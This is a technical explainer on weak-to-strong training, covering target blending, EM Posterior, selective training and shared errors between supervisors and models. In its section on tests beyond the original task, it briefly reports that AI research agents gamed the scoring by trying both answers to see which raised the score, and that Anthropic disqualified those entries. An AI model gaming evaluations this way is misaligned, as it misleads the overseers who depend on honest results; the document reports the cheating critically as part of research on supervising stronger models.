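The strong model's own predictions might reveal which weak labels are wrong, whereas limiting how much the model can change during training does not. A trainer can blend these predictions into the training targets, which should help if the model is often right where the weak supervisor is wrong. Blending has produced some of the largest reported gains in weak-to-strong training, but it has also failed, including on tasks where the model's own predictions were poor.

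A blend can beat both of its sources if confidence is a good guide to which one is right. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor and the strong model were both right on 50 and disagreed on 30, and the model scored 70 by itself. A blend that sides with the more confident source scores 74 if that source is right in 24 of the disagreements. If it is right in only 18, the blend scores 68, which is lower than the model's own score, so the trainer would do better to ignore the labels.

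The model's predictions can come from the frozen base model, the student as it trains, or a calculation that also estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each question.

### Predictions from the frozen model

The simplest way to blend targets is to prompt the base model once, before training, and average its probabilities with the weak labels. These probabilities stay fixed during training, as they do with the equivalent KL penalty, so the student's early mistakes can't affect them.

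The result depends heavily on the prompt. If the base model gives "true" a probability of 0.5 on every question, an even blend turns a weak label of 0.3 into 0.4 and one of 0.8 into 0.65. Every target stays on the same side of 0.5 as its weak label, so the blend makes the labels less confident without correcting any of them. The Llama models in the ICM experiments were close to this on two of the three tasks, where their zero-shot accuracy was about 50%.

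A better prompt may solve much of this problem without any true labels. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* tests prompts containing several randomly labelled examples on the ICM datasets. These prompts closed 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the examples presumably helped by showing the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer it.

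Mixing in the model's own predictions, even accurate ones, makes it harder for the model to learn something new from the labels. In experiments by Somerstep and colleagues, student models learned little of the pirate style when half of their training answers came from the original model.

### Predictions from the student as it trains

The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues uses the student's current predictions instead. On a yes-or-no question, let w be the weak label and f the student's probability of "true". The loss is

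(1 − α) × CE(w, f) + α × CE(f̂, f)

where CE(target, prediction) is the cross-entropy, and f̂ is 1 if f is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. This is the same as training on the blended target (1 − α)w + αf̂.

Rounding the student's prediction is essential. Cross-entropy pushes the student's score in proportion to the difference between the target and f. If the trainer blended in f itself and treated the target as fixed, that difference would be

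(1 − α)w + αf − f = (1 − α)(w − f)

which is the ordinary push towards the weak label, only weaker. The student would learn the same thing more slowly. With rounding, a student at 0.8 whose weak label is 0.3 has a target of 0.65 when α is 0.5, so it can keep answering "true".

Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. A gradual increase makes sense because the student's predictions are of little use until it has learned from the labels which task to do.

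They set the threshold t separately for each batch of examples, so that exactly half of the predictions were above it. This keeps the student from reinforcing a tendency to give every question the same answer. Setting the threshold this way usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few settings. It also assumes that half of the right answers are "true", as they were in these datasets. With other data, the trainer would have to estimate the proportion from the weak labels.

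The rule is also imprecise in small batches. In a batch of 32 examples drawn at random from balanced data, the number of true ones differs from 16 by about 2.2 on average, so even a student that ranked all the examples perfectly would round about two of them the wrong way. In their experiments on reversing the divergence, Yao and colleagues set α to only 0.2 because the confidence loss was unstable within small batches. The loss improved their students slightly.

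### Where the confidence loss helps

The rise in median PGR mentioned earlier, from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, was for Burns and colleagues' smallest supervisor and largest student. On many of the 22 text datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. It improved mainly by copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with the supervisor.

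For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. It also helped little, or hurt, when the supervisor was nearly as capable as the student. We'd expect this if the benefit comes from the student's own knowledge, because a student that knows little more than its supervisor can correct few of the supervisor's mistakes. EleutherAI found weak evidence that the loss helps, using an 8-billion-parameter student, which is much smaller than the largest GPT-4-family models.

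A large gap doesn't guarantee a benefit, though. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from either GPT-2 or a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA). The table gives the PGR for each combination:

| Supervisor and task | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Product loss |
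|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases. On BoolQ with GPT-2's labels, which were only about 65% accurate, it made the student worse than its supervisor.

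The product loss in the last column is another idea from Burns and colleagues. Its target is proportional to the product of the weak label and the student's current probability for each answer. In log odds, this means

target = log odds of w + log odds of f

so if the weak label favours "false", the target is always lower than the student's current prediction. A student at 0.95 with a weak label of 0.3 gets a target of 0.89. The push is gentle, but it never stops, whereas the confidence loss with α = 0.5 stops pushing once the student reaches 0.65. The product loss therefore delays copying on a disputed question more than it prevents it.

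That may be why the product loss did much worse than the confidence loss in Burns and colleagues' preliminary tests, although it consistently beat plain fine-tuning on the two tasks they tried. Using a geometric mean instead of the product gave no benefit. The two losses usually perform about equally in Lang and colleagues' results. The product loss needs no threshold calculated across a batch, so it might be easier to adapt to tasks where the model writes text.

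### How a moving anchor can reinforce mistakes

The confidence loss anchors the student to its own current predictions, so the anchor can change during training. Suppose the weak label is 0.3, α is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.5. The loss pulls a student that predicts 0.51 towards 0.825, but it pulls one that predicts 0.49 towards 0.075. A tiny difference early in training can therefore determine which answer the student ends up giving.

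If α is at least 0.5, no weak label can move the student back across this threshold on its own, because the target is at least 0.5 whenever the student predicts "true". With the α of 0.2 that Yao and colleagues used, any weak label below 0.375 still could. Training on similar questions can also correct the student, because it uses the same weights to answer them, but this won't help if the student makes the same mistake on all of them.

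EleutherAI notes in discussing its relabelling experiments that a student trained for many rounds on its own labels might settle on whatever pattern is most salient to it, even if that pattern is unrelated to the task. The confidence loss should limit this drift because it always gives the weak labels some weight, though only a quarter at α = 0.75.

### Estimating when the supervisor is wrong

Neither kind of blend accounts for how the supervisor's accuracy varies from question to question. A method called EM Posterior is meant to estimate this variation. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 invented it while working as AI agents on weak-to-strong training for Wen and colleagues. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating hidden values, here the true labels, and refitting a model to those estimates.

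The task is to predict which of two chat replies, A or B, people preferred. The method works as follows:

1. Ask the frozen base model which reply is better, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. Three prompts and two orders give six margins, where each margin is log P(A) − log P(B).
2. Turn the margins into a prior probability π that A is better.
3. Describe each comparison by the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether the average margin agrees with the supervisor.
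4. Use these features to estimate two probabilities for each comparison. T is the chance that the supervisor picks A when A really is better, and F is the chance that it picks A when B is better.
5. Combine the prior and the weak label by Bayes' rule, then adjust the results so that the confident ones are sharper and the uncertain ones softer.
6. Fine-tune the student on these probabilities. Estimate T and F again with the help of the student's predictions, recalculate the targets, and repeat, for two rounds in total.

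When the supervisor picks B, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of

π(1 − T) / [π(1 − T) + (1 − π)(1 − F)]

T and F vary between comparisons, so the method can follow the label where the supervisor seems reliable and the prior where the supervisor seems to be guessing. A KL penalty with a single strength can't do this.

The method can also account for a supervisor that favours one answer. If T is 0.8 and F is 0.6, the supervisor picks A too often, so a vote for A is weak evidence. From even odds, a vote for A raises the probability of A only to 0.57, while a vote for B lowers it to 0.33.

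The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The training comparisons came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human preferences between chat replies. The team tested students on held-out comparisons from the same collections and on the benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. EM Posterior reached a PGR of 0.78, compared with 0.23 for the best method the human researchers had tuned. The researchers' methods included training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, and eliciting labels from the strong model without a supervisor.

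A posterior that accounts for the supervisor's reliability therefore seems much better than either source alone, at least on this task. But the 0.78 doesn't separate the gains from better prompting, the error estimates and the extra rounds of training.

### Why the prior has to be accurate

EM Posterior never sees a true label, so it can judge the supervisor only by comparing its answers with the base model's. For any comparison,

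P(supervisor picks A) = πT + (1 − π)F

If the prior is 0.5 everywhere, this is the average of T and F. A supervisor that is right 90% of the time (T = 0.9, F = 0.1) and one that guesses at random (T = F = 0.5) would both pick A half the time, so their labels would give no way to tell them apart.

An overconfident prior is worse. Suppose the base model always gives its preferred reply a probability of 0.9 but is right only 60% of the time, while the supervisor is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 56% of comparisons. A method that treats the 0.9 as accurate will estimate that the supervisor is right 57.5% of the time, because only that value fits the observed agreement. When the two disagree, the method gives the base model's answer a probability of 0.87, even though the supervisor is right in 73% of those cases.

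Estimating again after training the student could help, because the student may be more accurate than the base model. But the student's training targets were based partly on the weak labels. If it has learned a systematic error from those labels, its predictions will make the supervisor's error look correct.

### Tests beyond the original task

The agents could submit predictions for scoring against the true test labels as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set essentially a validation set, used for choosing between methods. Suppose an agent tries 100 equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 0.05. The one with the highest score will look about 0.13 better than it is. Luck of that size could explain part of the rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.78, but not all of it. The agents also found cruder ways to exploit the scoring, such as trying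 both answers to a question to see which raised the score. Anthropic says it disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

Moving a method to a new task is a better test. The team applied two of the agents' methods to checking maths answers and checking code, allowing themselves to retune settings but not to change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results:

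| Method | PGR on maths | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| A method that relied heavily on zero-shot predictions | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

The strong model's zero-shot predictions were much weaker on code. Wen and colleagues don't say whether the second method was EM Posterior, but EM Posterior depends on the base model's prompted answers in the same way.

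They tried an EM-based posterior method of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and a helpfulness preference dataset. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the base model's margins, which were too small to correct many labels. For instance, a margin of 0.1 in favor of answer A gives a prior of only 0.525. If a supervisor who is right 80% of the time picks B, the posterior for A is 0.22, almost the same as the 0.20 from the label alone.

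Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew. They asked it only for a single letter, A or B, and suggest letting it reason first. That is plausible, given how much a better prompt can improve on zero-shot accuracy. Still, the trial shows that a stronger model doesn't automatically provide a stronger prior. Since the accuracy and confidence of the margins both matter, a trainer could test them against a small set of carefully verified answers before relying on them.

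### Choosing between sources instead of averaging them

If the model's predictions are good on only some questions, the trainer could use them just for those questions. Lang and colleagues do this with a classifier called P(IK), for "probability that I know", which predicts whether the strong model will answer a question correctly.

The classifier learns from a different dataset that has true labels, usually a set of science exam questions called ARC. The strong model answers each question, and the classifier learns to predict which answers are right. On the weakly labelled questions, the strong model trains on its own answer if the classifier's score, P(IK), is above 80%. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions in the same batch. For example, the classifier gave 99.6% to a question about whether cancer results from an unregulated cell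 cycle, and 13.4% to one that proposed "acid snow" as the result of nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolving in rain.

Selective training had the highest PGR in all six of the cases in the earlier table. It even helped on BoolQ with GPT-2's labels, where it reached 0.15 while both of the other losses did harm. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because selective training uses true labels from another dataset and the other methods don't. Lang and colleagues' tests of the separate parts, with the Qwen supervisor, show how much this matters:

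| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Adjusted weak labels, no classifier | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Classifier trained but not used to choose labels | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Selection without the adjustment | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Full method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Training the classifier also changes the student, because the two share a network. That change alone produced about three quarters of the full method's gain on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. So choosing between sources clearly helped on CosmosQA, but the evidence is weaker on the other two tasks. On SciQ, the supervisor and the ceiling are less than 10 points apart, so one point of accuracy changes PGR by about 0.1.

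The classifier also has to work on the new task. After training on ARC, it predicted which SciQ questions the model would get right with an AUROC of 0.89. On school maths problems (GSM8K), its AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier trained on maths problems reached 0.69, so the model's activations contained some information about which problems it could solve, but the classifier trained on science questions didn't detect it. On an unfamiliar task, selective training could therefore replace good weak labels with the student's own mistakes.

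*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier result that averaging two flawed sources leaves some error however much data there is. In the paper's mathematical model, having the strong model rewrite the weak labels also leaves some error, because the strong model's uncertainty about which concept the labels are meant to teach never fully disappears.

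They propose using the weak answers only to identify which of the strong model's existing behaviours the supervisor wants. In a small test, they grouped the strong model's outputs, found the group most similar to the weak answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on it. The student learned the intended persona without losing accuracy. Rewriting the labels also preserved accuracy but taught less of the persona. However, they assumed that the strong model's outputs already included the wanted persona, and the method can't teach a behaviour that the model never shows.

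A trainer can also leave the student's beliefs out of the targets and keep only the weak labels that are probably right. Burns and colleagues tried this by keeping the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, had much more success with a small network that uses the supervisor's activations at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer is right. They trained this network on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with known answers, and used it to filter weak labels on five other multiple-choice datasets. One supervisor, with a billion parameters, was right only 43.1% of the time. Its 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before fine-tuning, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels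 and 80.9% after training on the filtered ones. Training on the same number of true labels gave 81.2%. Across eight pairs of models, students trained on filtered labels performed statistically indistinguishably from those trained on true labels in five pairs and significantly better in one.

Where true labels exist for a similar task, filtering out the supervisor's errors may therefore work better than blending in the student's predictions. But the filter became less reliable when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Filtering can also leave gaps in the training data. If a supervisor gets nearly every question with a negation wrong, a good filter will remove most of those questions. The student must then answer such questions using what it learned from the remaining data and from pretraining.

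## What happens when the supervisor and the pretrained model share errors?

Choosing between two sources, or blending them, can correct a mistake only if one of the sources is right. The benefit of an anchor therefore depends on how accurate the weak supervisor and the pretrained model each are, and on how often they get the same questions wrong.

Suppose the supervisor and the pretrained model are each wrong on 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of the questions (0.2 × 0.2) and they disagree on 32%. A trainer who always knew which source to trust could reduce the error rate to 4%. If they share half their errors, both are wrong on 10% and they disagree on only 20%, so even this trainer would get 10% of the answers wrong.

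*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives the general formula. For error rates p₁ and p₂,

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors. With both error rates at 20%, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | They disagree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 32% | 5.9% |
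| 0.375 (half in common) | 10% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 12.8% | 15.6% |
| 1 (all in common) | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Shared errors also make the student overconfident. If it applied Bayes' rule and assumed independent errors, it would assign 94% probability to every answer its two sources agreed on. When the sources have half their errors in common, only 87.5% of those answers are right. Suppose the right answer to a question is "true", and the weak label gives it a probability of 0.3 and the pretrained model gives it 0.2. Any weighted average of the two lies between 0.2 and 0.3, so the student answers "false" whatever weights the trainer chooses. Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 0.10, which is further from the truth than either source.

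The same ceiling applies to any number of sources. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that a method that picks one of the existing answers can't be right more often than 1 − β, where β is the share of questions on which every source is wrong. A trained student can sometimes do better, because it also learns from other questions. If both sources get only a few of many similar questions wrong, the student may learn the right rule from the rest. It gets no such help if both sources make the same mistake on a whole class of questions.

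### Similarity and the gain from weak labels

Accurate models agree a lot simply because both are usually right. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

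κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is that chance for two independent models with the same accuracies. In the opening example, expected agreement is 0.68. If the sources share half their errors, observed agreement is 0.80, so κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. κ is 0 for independent sources and 1 for identical, fully confident ones. On questions with more than two options, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike some earlier measures.

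Goel and colleagues then tested whether similarity predicts the gain from weak-to-strong training. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of Burns and colleagues' text tasks with the confidence loss. The more similar the supervisor and the student were before training, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. When they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explains only about 12% of the variation in gains that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained. Goel and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish causation. To do that, they would need to make a model less similar without making it less capable. In Liu and colleagues' theory, which covers a linear setting, the student also gains more when it and its supervisor represent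 the misleading features differently.

The average accuracies also show how much the two models' errors overlapped:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling (trained on true labels) | 86.3% |
| Supervisor and ceiling model combined, if a judge always picked the right one | 89.2% |

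The last figure implies that the supervisor and the ceiling model were both wrong on 10.8% of questions. If their errors were independent, they would both have been wrong on about 2.8%. The supervisor therefore also got wrong nearly four fifths of the questions the ceiling model missed, although averaging over easy and hard tasks exaggerates the overlap somewhat.

The supervisor still got some questions right that the ceiling model got wrong, and the student answered 42.2% of these correctly. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the supervisor passed on knowledge of its own. Part of the effect may be luck, because two fine-tuned copies of the same model would differ on borderline questions anyway. But if the effect is real, a strong anchor would reduce it. The student's starting beliefs were less accurate on average than its labels here, and it already fell back on those beliefs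 more on new questions than on its training questions.

### Better models have more errors in common

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two broad sets of difficult questions, matching each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and it was stronger among instruction-tuned models.

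Two models can share fewer errors in total even as their errors become more correlated. If both models improve from a 20% error rate to 10% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the share of questions that both get wrong falls from 8.8% to 6.4%. But those questions now make up 64% of each model's errors, up from 44%, so each model can correct a smaller share of the other's mistakes.

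When a question has several possible answers, two models can be wrong in different ways, and the trainer can tell from their disagreement that at least one is wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option. This happened 60% of the time among 71 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time among 349 models on another, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this agreement, since good models will agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

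Choosing a supervisor from a different model family may do little to prevent shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* covers 15 open models and reports that pairing models across families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 when their judgements were read with one type of probe. With that probe, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Error rates varied so much between models that choosing an accurate one mattered more than choosing one from a different family.

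Adding more supervisors helps less than one would hope, too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes to which k judges are equivalent is

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where ρ is now the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

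Pairwise correlations can understate how often models fail together. Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 5.2% of a set of competition maths problems, more than twice the share predicted from their pairwise correlations. That was only 17 problems, so the figure is imprecise. Multiple-choice questions can also hide joint failures. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions, every model failed on the same 12.7% of them.

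### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

Comparing the supervisor's answers with the pretrained model's shows how their errors differ, but not what error they share. Suppose the supervisor estimates a quantity at 5 and the pretrained model estimates it at 7. The truth could be 6, with errors of −1 and +1, or it could be 10, with errors of −5 and −3. A trainer who doesn't know the true value can't distinguish these cases.

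Li and Cai prove that this can change the best decision. They describe two situations that the trainer can't tell apart using unlabelled data, however much of it there is. In one, the student does best if the trainer gives two supervisors weights of 5/8 and 3/8, and in the other the best weights are reversed. Their theory also suggests that a few checked answers could help a lot, because with two supervisors and a linear student, the missing information about the best weights is a single number, however many features the student has.

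Some shared errors can be detected without labels because the models contradict themselves. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. On three text datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and the check alone could prove lower bounds of 2% to 11%. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right, so the check misses the error. The check therefore catches careless errors better than settled misconceptions, which tend to be consistent.

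Asking one model the same question many times doesn't solve the problem either. Ding (2026) examined runs in which models answered hard science questions 50 times each (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*). When GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. In a smaller test, GPT and Claude models also picked some of the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

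### Mixing two biased sources

When the answers are numbers or probabilities, shared errors appear as an extra term in the student's average error. In their 2025 paper, Somerstep and colleagues describe a language model's output as a mixture of "concepts", which could be personas or ways of approaching a task:

P(y | x) = Σ P(k | x) P(y | x, k)

Here x is the question, y the answer and k the concept. The strong model is assumed to answer correctly under each concept but to use the concepts in the wrong proportions. The supervisor's labels come from the concepts the developer wants, but its answers under each one are worse than the strong model's. In the pirate test, for example, the strong model had the correct facts, while the weak models had the desired style.

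Suppose the student trains on a mixture, with weight η on the pretrained model's own answers and 1 − η on the weak labels. With enough data it settles on the weighted average of the two, and its mean squared error is

η²b₀² + (1 − η)²b_w² + 2η(1 − η)s

where b₀² and b_w² are the mean squared errors of the pretrained model and the supervisor, and s is the average product of their errors. (Somerstep and colleagues print slightly different coefficients, but these follow from expanding the square.) If both sources have a squared error of 0.2 and the trainer mixes them evenly, the student's error depends entirely on s:

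| How the two errors relate | s | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.10 |
| Partly shared | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Identical | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Exactly opposite | −0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows that mixing can in principle reach the truth. But the supervisor and the model must have opposite errors, and the trainer can't find the right η without true answers. Opposite errors also seem unusual between people and models. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared forecasts by people and language models and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling a model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

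### Rewriting the labels instead

In label refinement, the strong model rewrites the labels after seeing some weakly labelled examples. This avoids averaging but still leaves some error, because the strong model sometimes infers the wrong concept. If it does so 5% of the time, 5% of the new labels come from the wrong concept, and writing more labels does not lower that share.

This leftover error may be very small if the prompt contains many examples. But the earlier guarantee from Somerstep and colleagues assumes that the supervisor's errors don't resemble any of the strong model's other concepts, and a shared misconception breaks this assumption. Suppose the strong model can answer as an expert, who states a certain kind of misconception 2% of the time, or as an ordinary person, who does so 20% of the time. If 4 of the 20 examples in the prompt contain such a misconception, the examples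 are about 390 times as likely to have come from an ordinary person as from an expert. Adding more examples like these would only make the strong model more likely to answer as an ordinary person.

Somerstep and colleagues' 2025 paper also describes a procedure that, in theory, leaves no error at all:

1. Separate the strong model's outputs into concepts and estimate how it answers under each one.
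2. Do the same for the weak labels, and estimate how often the supervisor uses each concept.
3. Match each of the supervisor's concepts to the most similar one in the original data.
4. Combine the strong model's answers with the supervisor's proportions.

The result converges on the wanted model as the amount of data grows without limit. Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure idealized and say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. It requires a mathematical description of every concept in a language model, and it can need a huge amount of data. In one of their regression examples, the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/8), where n is the number of examples, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many examples. Their persona test used only a rough version of the procedure.

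The matching step also requires each of the supervisor's concepts to resemble its counterpart in the strong model more than any other concept there. If a human supervisor's honest attempt at expert answers most resembles the strong model's concept of an ordinary person, the procedure will choose that concept, and the result is again the human simulator.

A more basic limitation is that the procedure assumes the strong model already answers correctly under the wanted concept. If the model believes a misconception even when it answers as an expert, the procedure reproduces that misconception. It removes only the error that comes from using concepts in the wrong proportions. The assumption is reasonable for pirate talk, where the strong model knows both the style and the facts. It is much less secure for questions that people commonly get wrong, because the evidence is mixed on whether models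 represent the right answers to them.

In the team's test on school maths problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned more from answers written by GPT-4o than from refined labels. The test doesn't show whether the remaining gap comes from choosing the wrong concept, because GPT-4o may simply have known more mathematics than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### People as supervisors

In most weak-to-strong experiments, a small model stands in for the human supervisor. It has usually learned from much the same text as the student, so the two may share more errors than a person and a model would. But the student learned from human writing, so it may have picked up human errors.

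Direct comparisons mostly find that a person and a model share fewer errors than two models do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and a model, and at 0.60 between two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and models tell real images from synthetic ones. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.34 between a person's results and a model's, and 0.66 to 0.84 between models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a study of 2,133 medical cases in which errors also differed more between doctors and models than between models.

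Kohli's results fit this pattern because the study counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The nine model judges therefore shared mistakes that most people don't make, and a human supervisor could have corrected many of them.

In one case, human and model errors looked almost independent. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared the majority vote of 48 experts with a pair of fine-tuned models on 89 management research pitches. Both were wrong on 20 pitches, close to the 19 or so expected if their errors were independent.

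People and models often share errors. In Shi and colleagues' data, groups of three people were wrong on 37.5% of questions and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 34.7%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with 13% if their errors had been independent. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models made similar mistakes on many of the same everyday reasoning problems. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found a moderate correlation between how often students chose a wrong option and how much probability models gave it. The correlation was about as strong for large models as for small ones, so making a model larger may not move it away from human errors.

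On ordinary tasks, experiments with model supervisors may overstate how much a person's errors overlap with the strong model's, so an anchor could correct more of a person's errors than those experiments suggest. This conclusion is tentative because Shi and colleagues compared two leading models with each other, not a small model with a large one. Goel and colleagues' trend suggests that the errors of a weak supervisor and a strong student would overlap less than those of two leading models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.28 among 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, when the models were matched for how often they answered "true". That is lower than the 0.41 for people and a model, although the tasks were different.

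A low correlation can also hide the shared errors, which matter most. Suppose half of a person's mistakes are misconceptions that the pretrained model shares, and the other half are random slips. The slips lower the correlation, but a student with plenty of data learns to ignore them. Its remaining errors are mainly the shared misconceptions, which an anchor can't correct.

Experiments that use a small model as the supervisor probably understate how often a human supervisor and a large student would share popular misconceptions. Human labelers and a large student can both pick up a misconception that is common in human writing, but a small model may never have learned it. On TruthfulQA, the smallest GPT-3 models repeated fewer popular falsehoods than the largest. An experiment with a small supervisor could therefore make anchoring look safest on the questions where a human supervisor and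 the student would make the same mistake.

The overlap in errors also grows when people use AI to help them label. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, Shi and colleagues' groups were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they chose from answers the model had suggested. The groups with help therefore corrected fewer of the model's errors, although the team did not design the comparison to show whether the suggestions caused the drop.

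Even when people and models make different mistakes, someone has to work out which of them is right. A perfect judge choosing between Sonnet's answers and those of the unaided groups would have been right on 78% of Shi and colleagues' questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The team tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and types of help. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below using the better of the two sources alone.

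## Should the anchor be a base model or an instruction-tuned one?

Developers usually have both a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions, and either could serve as the anchor. The base model's confidence usually matches its accuracy more closely. The instruction-tuned version repeats fewer popular falsehoods but tends to agree more readily with whoever is asking. The better choice therefore depends partly on which errors the weak supervisor makes.

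With a KL penalty or blended targets, the anchor can be a different model from the one the student starts from. For example, a trainer can start the student from the base weights and blend the tuned model's answers into the targets. Weight averaging, however, normally requires the student to start from the weights it will later be averaged with.

### What each version responds to

A base model continues text, so its answer depends on what kind of text the prompt resembles. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The largest gave reliable probabilities when the prompt listed lettered options and asked for a letter. Worked examples improved the probabilities further, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made the probabilities and the answers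 significantly worse.

A tuned model treats the prompt as a request, so it needs less of this preparation. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, describes tuning as unlocking abilities that were hard to draw out with prompts alone. The tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so it could teach the model relatively little that was new. But it fitted the model to the preferences of the people who wrote and ranked its training examples, and those people make mistakes.

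Tuning doesn't always make a model less sensitive to wording. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), paraphrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2 Chat more than those of the Llama 2 base model.

### Why an anchor needs calibrated probabilities

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it assigns a probability of 0.8 should be correct.

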